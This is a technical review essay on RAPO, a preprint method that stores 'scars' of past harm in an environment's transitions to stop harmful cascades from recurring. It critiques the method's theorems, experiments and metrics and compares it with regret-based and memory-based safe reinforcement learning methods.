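Suppose a program recommends a video that reaches a group of vulnerable viewers, and complaints arrive weeks later. The site penalises the program for a while, but the penalty lapses after the complaints stop. When someone uploads the video again, the program observes the same things as the first time, so it recommends the video and the same harm follows. The RAPO preprint calls this "replay", a term unrelated to replay buffers.

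RAPO keeps two numbers for each region of the environment, such as a user account or a warehouse aisle. The harm trace rises when harm arrives and then fades. The scar grows while the trace is above a threshold, and it never fades. With the settings in the experiments, the updates at each step are

new trace = 0.9 × trace + 0.5 × harm × the region's share of the blame

new scar = scar + 0.05 × max( 0, trace − 0.3 )

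In the simulation, harm occurs 50 steps after the activity that causes it. RAPO looks up which sensitive regions were active 50 steps earlier and divides the blame equally among them.

Suppose ten sensitive accounts are active. Each adds 0.1 to the harm score, bringing it to its maximum of 1, and each gets a tenth of the blame. If the same ten stay active, their traces climb towards 0.5 and pass the threshold after nine steps. Their scars reach 0.5 about 60 steps later. Once the harm stops, the traces lose 10% per step and soon vanish, but the scars remain.

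The traces and scars then change where activity is likely to go next:

new probability of a destination ∝ old probability × exp( −trace − 2 × scar )

RAPO rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. A lower clip limits how far the reweighting can shrink a transition.

RAPO's agent learns with PPO from its reward and a penalty for harm. This objective does not compare the agent's result with another policy's, so RAPO does not minimise regret. The "regret" in its name refers to a record of past harm.

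### Why actions or transitions have to change

The preprint's main theorem concerns environments with stationary transitions, where the response to a given observable state and action doesn't depend on the past. In such an environment, recurrence can fall only if the agent acts differently when the trigger returns.

The proof compares the two exposures step by step. If both start in the same observable state and the agent chooses each action with the same probability, the environment responds with the same probabilities, so the next state has the same distribution in both exposures. Repeating the argument for each later step shows that a large cascade is equally likely in both exposures. Making it less likely the second time requires changing either the action probabilities or the transition probabilities.

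This is true, but it follows almost directly from the definition of an MDP, and it gives no reason to prefer changing the transitions. An agent that doesn't promote the video again also prevents the harm. The preprint treats such "persistent avoidance" as a drawback, which makes sense if the avoided action is useful elsewhere, as when an agent stops promoting all videos because one was harmful. If the action is a bad idea in general, the agent should avoid it.

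### What a scar does to the odds

A second result bounds how much the scars help. Suppose every harmful destination has a scar at least Δ larger than every safe one, and the traces have faded. With a scar weight of w, reweighting gives

new odds of entering a harmful region ≤ exp( −w × Δ ) × old odds

With a weight of 2 and a gap of 0.5, the factor is exp(−1), or 0.37. If activity was equally likely to enter a harmful region or a safe one, the odds of entering the harmful one fall from 1 to 0.37, and the probability from 0.5 to 0.27. The effect compounds when a cascade has to get through several such steps, so the chance of getting through three in a row falls from 12.5% to 2%.

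The same scars have much less effect where the harmful route is almost the only one, lowering a probability of 0.99 only to 0.97. If every available destination has the same scar, the rescaling completely cancels the reweighting. Scars can therefore steer activity around a harmful region, but they have little effect once activity is deep inside one.

The bound also omits the lower clip, so it overstates the method's protection whenever the clip takes effect. Suppose the clip stops the factor for a scarred destination from falling below 0.5, while a safe destination keeps a factor of 1. The odds in the first example could fall by at most half, leaving a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.27.

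### Expose, wait and expose again

RAPO's main test uses a simulated network of 250 nodes, much like user accounts. Active nodes may activate their neighbours. At each step, the agent chooses an aggressive, moderate or conservative way of starting new activity. Between 15% and 25% of the nodes form a connected sensitive area, and activity there causes the delayed harm.

The test has three phases:

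1. The agent meets a stimulus, one of 20 fixed patterns of starting points, for 500 steps.
2. The stimulus disappears for 200 steps, which gives the harm traces time to fade.
3. The same stimulus returns for another 500 steps under matching observable conditions.

The policy is frozen throughout, so it can't learn from the first exposure. The test also clears the agent's own memory before the stimulus returns, but leaves the scars in place.

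The main score, re-amplification, is the peak number of active nodes in the second exposure divided by the peak in the first. A score of 1 means the cascade came back at full size. The table gives averages over ten random networks with 20 episodes each. "Sensitive activity" is the total activity in the sensitive area during the second exposure divided by the total during the first. "Return" is the reward during the second exposure, relative to that of an agent trained only for reward.

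| Method | Re-amplification | Sensitive activity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.08 | 1.03 | 100% |
| Policy shown the traces and scars | 0.98 | 0.98 | 96% |
| Recurrent policy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 95% |
| Shield, matched to RAPO's return | 0.78 | 0.79 | 82% |
| RAPO | 0.33 | 0.31 | 82% |
| RAPO, reweighting off in the second exposure | 0.91 | 0.92 | 82% |

The shield simulates 100 steps ahead and blocks actions that it predicts will cause too much sensitive activity. The last row is the best evidence for RAPO's explanation of why it works. The trained policy and the scars are the same there, but the scars no longer affect the transitions, and most of the recurrence returns.

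### What the comparison leaves open

The test can't measure how useful an agent's own memory is, because it deletes that memory before the second exposure. The recurrent policy would have struggled even without the deletion, because it reads only the last 50 observations and the wait lasts 200 steps.

The policy that observes the traces and scars is a stronger comparison, because the scars persist through the wait. It could have switched to the conservative strategy whenever the scars were high. The theorem allows this, since its conclusion that recurrence persists applies only if actions *don't* change. The policy's score of 0.98 therefore describes one trained agent and doesn't prove that memory has to change the environment to work.

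That policy may have failed to adapt for several reasons. The conservative strategy may do little to limit the cascade, in which case no policy could score well with these three actions. A run that used the conservative strategy throughout would help settle this. The delay may also have made learning hard. With the PPO setting used here, a surprise 50 steps after an action has at most 8% of the direct influence on that action's update that an immediate surprise has. The rest of the signal has to come through the network's predictions of future reward and cost.

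RAPO also had more control than the other methods, because it could change the probability of each later transition, while they could choose only among three ways of starting activity. A fairer comparison would let an agent that sees the scars decide which routes to restrict.

The shield's score of 0.78 is puzzling. Its rule uses only the current state, without memory, so by RAPO's theorem the two exposures should be about equally bad and the score should be close to 1. The lower score would make sense if the shield operated only in the second exposure, but then comparing the two exposures would mean something different for the shield than for the other methods.

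RAPO's return is also hard to explain. The preprint attributes the 18% loss to reweighting, because the policy that received the same memory without reweighting kept 96%. But when reweighting was switched off in the second exposure, the return stayed at 82%, even though the cascade grew almost to its original size. Perhaps training with reweighting produced a policy that earns less without it.

Because re-amplification is a ratio, it doesn't measure how much harm a method prevents from the start. Suppose one agent lets a cascade reach 20 nodes in both exposures, and another lets it reach 200 nodes and then 66. The second agent gets the better score, 0.33 against 1, even though its smaller cascade is more than three times as large as the first agent's. RAPO also halved the distance the cascade travelled, from 16.9 links to 8.4, and an absolute measure like this would be better for comparing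 RAPO with preventive methods.

The evidence comes from one researcher's simulations, and none of the competing methods minimised regret. The preprint is also unfinished in places, and one reference is still a placeholder with a note to verify it.

### Policies that do use a record of harm

Experiments elsewhere show that an agent can use such a record well without any change to how the environment responds. A small example in *SCPO* (2023) shows why the record matters. An episode lasts ten steps, and the agent's cumulative cost must not exceed 5. If the agent starts by taking the costly action at every step, it reaches the limit halfway through and has to switch to the free one. An agent that can't see its running total can't tell the two halves apart, so it has to guess when to switch. If it chooses by coin toss at each step, its average cost is 5, but it goes over the limit in 38% of episodes.

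*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. Once the budget runs out, the agent receives a large fixed penalty at every step. The task's own transitions stay the same. The method is a software wrapper around the environment, so it works with standard learning algorithms.

They tested the wrapper with three such algorithms on a task in which a pendulum has to swing upright while avoiding an unsafe range of angles. For each algorithm, they trained five policies and ran each 100 times. Every run stayed within the budget, while some runs of standard Lagrangian methods, which meet the constraint on average, exceeded it. On a harder navigation task, a few runs with the wrapper also exceeded the budget.

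The agents were clearly using the displayed budget. When Sootla and colleagues removed it from the observation in a double-pendulum task but kept the penalty, the policy became overcautious, leaving much of the budget unused and performing the task worse. Removing it made little difference on the single pendulum, because every run started from nearly the same position and used up the budget at about the same rate.

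Theory also gives reasons to expect this. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) argues that when the limit is on accumulated damage, an optimal policy needs to know only the current state and how much more damage the agent may cause. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show the agent its current penalty weights instead. They prove that this can solve problems for which no fixed set of weights works. Suppose a robot must spend half its time at each of two sites. With fixed weights, the robot stays at the site with the higher weight, or has no reason to move if the weights are equal. But if each site's weight rises while the robot neglects it, a robot that sees the weights can alternate.

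These results show that the failure of RAPO's rival reflects its task or training, not a general limit on what agents can do with memory. They don't prove that the rival should have succeeded, because in Sauté RL costs reduce the budget immediately and the budget resets each episode, whereas RAPO's agents had to deal with a 50-step delay and a 200-step wait.

### When the scars are wrong

If a site's complaint system blames a harmless support group for harm that started elsewhere, RAPO will place a scar on the group and keep steering activity away from it. The preprint warns that biased measures of harm could lead to discrimination, and that someone could use scars for censorship. It recommends waiting for several signals before adding to a scar, keeping logs that people can review, and letting people reverse mistakes.

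RAPO can also make the opposite error and miss real harm, because it divides the blame among the active sensitive accounts. With the published settings, if 20 sensitive accounts stay active, the harm score is still capped at 1 and each account gets a twentieth of the blame. Each account's trace then levels off at 0.25, below the threshold of 0.3, so no scar forms. The same happens in any steady cascade through more than 16 sensitive accounts, so the most widespread harm could occur without leaving a scar. Scars did form in the simulation, perhaps while the cascades were still small, but an operator would have to check this before relying on the method.

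Even a correct scar can become outdated. A warehouse may repair the floor in an aisle where robots used to slip. RAPO's remedy is to let scars fade slowly:

new scar = δ × scar + 0.05 × max( 0, trace − 0.3 )

where δ is between 0.95 and 0.999. At 0.999, a scar takes about 690 steps to halve, and 82% of it survives the 200-step wait. At 0.95, it halves in 14 steps and almost nothing survives. This version had a re-amplification of 0.38 instead of 0.33, so slow fading need not cost much protection over that wait. But the environment didn't change during the test, so the result doesn't show that RAPO recovers well when a danger disappears. The operator also has to guess how long the danger will last. If the trigger returns after the scar has faded, the harm can recur.

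Safety rules can become outdated even when no harm has occurred. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a car merging into traffic whose density and aggressiveness change. The proposed system forecasts these conditions and tightens the safety limits in advance. It also spreads the remaining safety budget over the remaining steps. With a budget of 6 and 30 steps left, the limit is 0.2 per step, and it falls further if the system predicts more danger or conditions that change faster than the agent can adapt.

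In simulated merging, this led to fewer safety violations than fixed limits, with competitive reward. An operator could use forecasts to adjust scars in a similar way, but they would have to be good forecasts. Tomashevskiy's system read the current conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car couldn't do.

### Remembering safety can get in the way of the task

Memory stored inside an agent can also fail to prevent harm when tasks change. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a series of tasks, such as pressing a button, and then repeated the series. Throughout, the arm had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug in its way. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard safe-learning method, broke this rule more often each time the button task began, including the second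 time.

Their alternative, Safe EWC, penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most on earlier tasks and subtracts safety costs from the reward. It avoided the rise in violations but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so it may have avoided violations partly because the robot arm hardly moved. The trade-off was milder on a four-legged robot that lost and regained its limbs, where Safe EWC had about a third of CPO's safety cost and almost the same reward.

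The experiments don't show how much of this safety came from remembering. Protecting the weights without subtracting safety costs left violations about as common as under ordinary PPO. None of the reported comparisons subtracts the costs without protecting the weights, so the subtraction may have produced most of the safety gain.

### One learner with both

Regret and memory aren't alternatives in principle. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give a learner a running total z of its constraint violations and prove a regret bound for it. The total rises when the agent exceeds its limit and falls when it stays below. The learner maximises

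modified reward = reward + Φ(z) − Φ(new z)

Φ is zero when z is negative, curves upward until z reaches a chosen width W, and then rises in a straight line with slope Λ. The penalty for a further violation therefore grows with how far the agent has already exceeded its limit, until z reaches W. If W is 100 and Λ is 10, one more unit of violation adds 0.05 to the penalty when z is 0, about 5 when z is 50, and 10 when z is above 100.

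A Lagrangian method has a similar effect, but it changes the reward formula whenever it adjusts the penalty weight, which makes tight regret bounds hard to prove. Here the formula stays fixed and only z changes. Yu and colleagues prove that total violation and regret against the best fixed policy that meets the constraint both grow no faster than √T, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier efficient methods for this setting had bounds of T^(2/3). Ignoring those factors, over a million steps the new bound averages 0.001 per step and the earlier one 0.01.

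The method is efficient only in a relative sense, since it needs on the order of 4 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations for 10 states, 4 actions and a million steps.

This memory also allows the error cancellation that Efroni and colleagues described. The changes in Φ cancel over the run, so the total penalty depends only on the final value of z. That suits a limit on average power use, but not a limit on injuries. The proof also assumes that the agent can always return to the states that matter in the long run, so it doesn't cover environments with traps. RAPO's scars don't shrink when the agent behaves well, but nobody has proved a regret bound for it.

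### Regret and memory side by side

The table compares typical versions of the three approaches. Memory in the agent includes intrinsic fear and stored lessons, and memory in the environment means RAPO.

| | Regret objective | Memory in the agent | Memory in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need a comparator? | Yes | No | No |
| Protection before the first harm | Yes, against dangers that training covers | None, unless someone supplies earlier failures | None |
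| Protection against repeats | Only if the value counts the harm and the policy doesn't forget | Often, until the agent forgets or someone resets it | Yes, even after someone resets the agent |
| When the world changes | Works if training covered the new conditions, or if the agent can adapt | May forget old limits, or follow them too rigidly | Old scars block safe routes, and new dangers have none |
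| Access required | A way to estimate the comparator's value | The agent's training or its inputs | Control over transitions, and records of what caused harm |
| Typical error | Accepting harm to some in return for larger benefits to others | Avoiding harmless lookalikes, or copying old mistakes | Blaming the wrong region |

The entries on comparators and access follow from how the methods work, as do the two "none" entries for protection before the first harm. With intrinsic fear, even an early catastrophe has little effect at first, because the fear penalty starts at zero and rises gradually during training.

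Experiments support the claim that regret can protect an agent in advance. Belaire and colleagues' regret-based agents often withstood attackers they hadn't encountered in training. But those tests measured lost reward under altered observations, not harm relative to a default policy. The PAIRED agents solved some mazes unlike those they had trained on, which supports the entry on changing conditions.

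Several experiments found fewer repeated failures when the agent kept the memory, and the robot-arm results show both kinds of problem that change can cause. The only evidence that memory in the environment prevents repeats comes from RAPO's simulations. The effect of a changing world on RAPO's scars and the danger of blaming the wrong region are both inferred from the formulas.

The entry on regret and repeated harm is also based on argument rather than experiment, because no experiment with RAD or PAIRED exposed an agent to a harmful trigger, waited, and exposed it again. RAPO's three-phase test could do this if it included a regret-trained agent, let every agent keep its memory and choose which routes to restrict, and counted the harm in both exposures.
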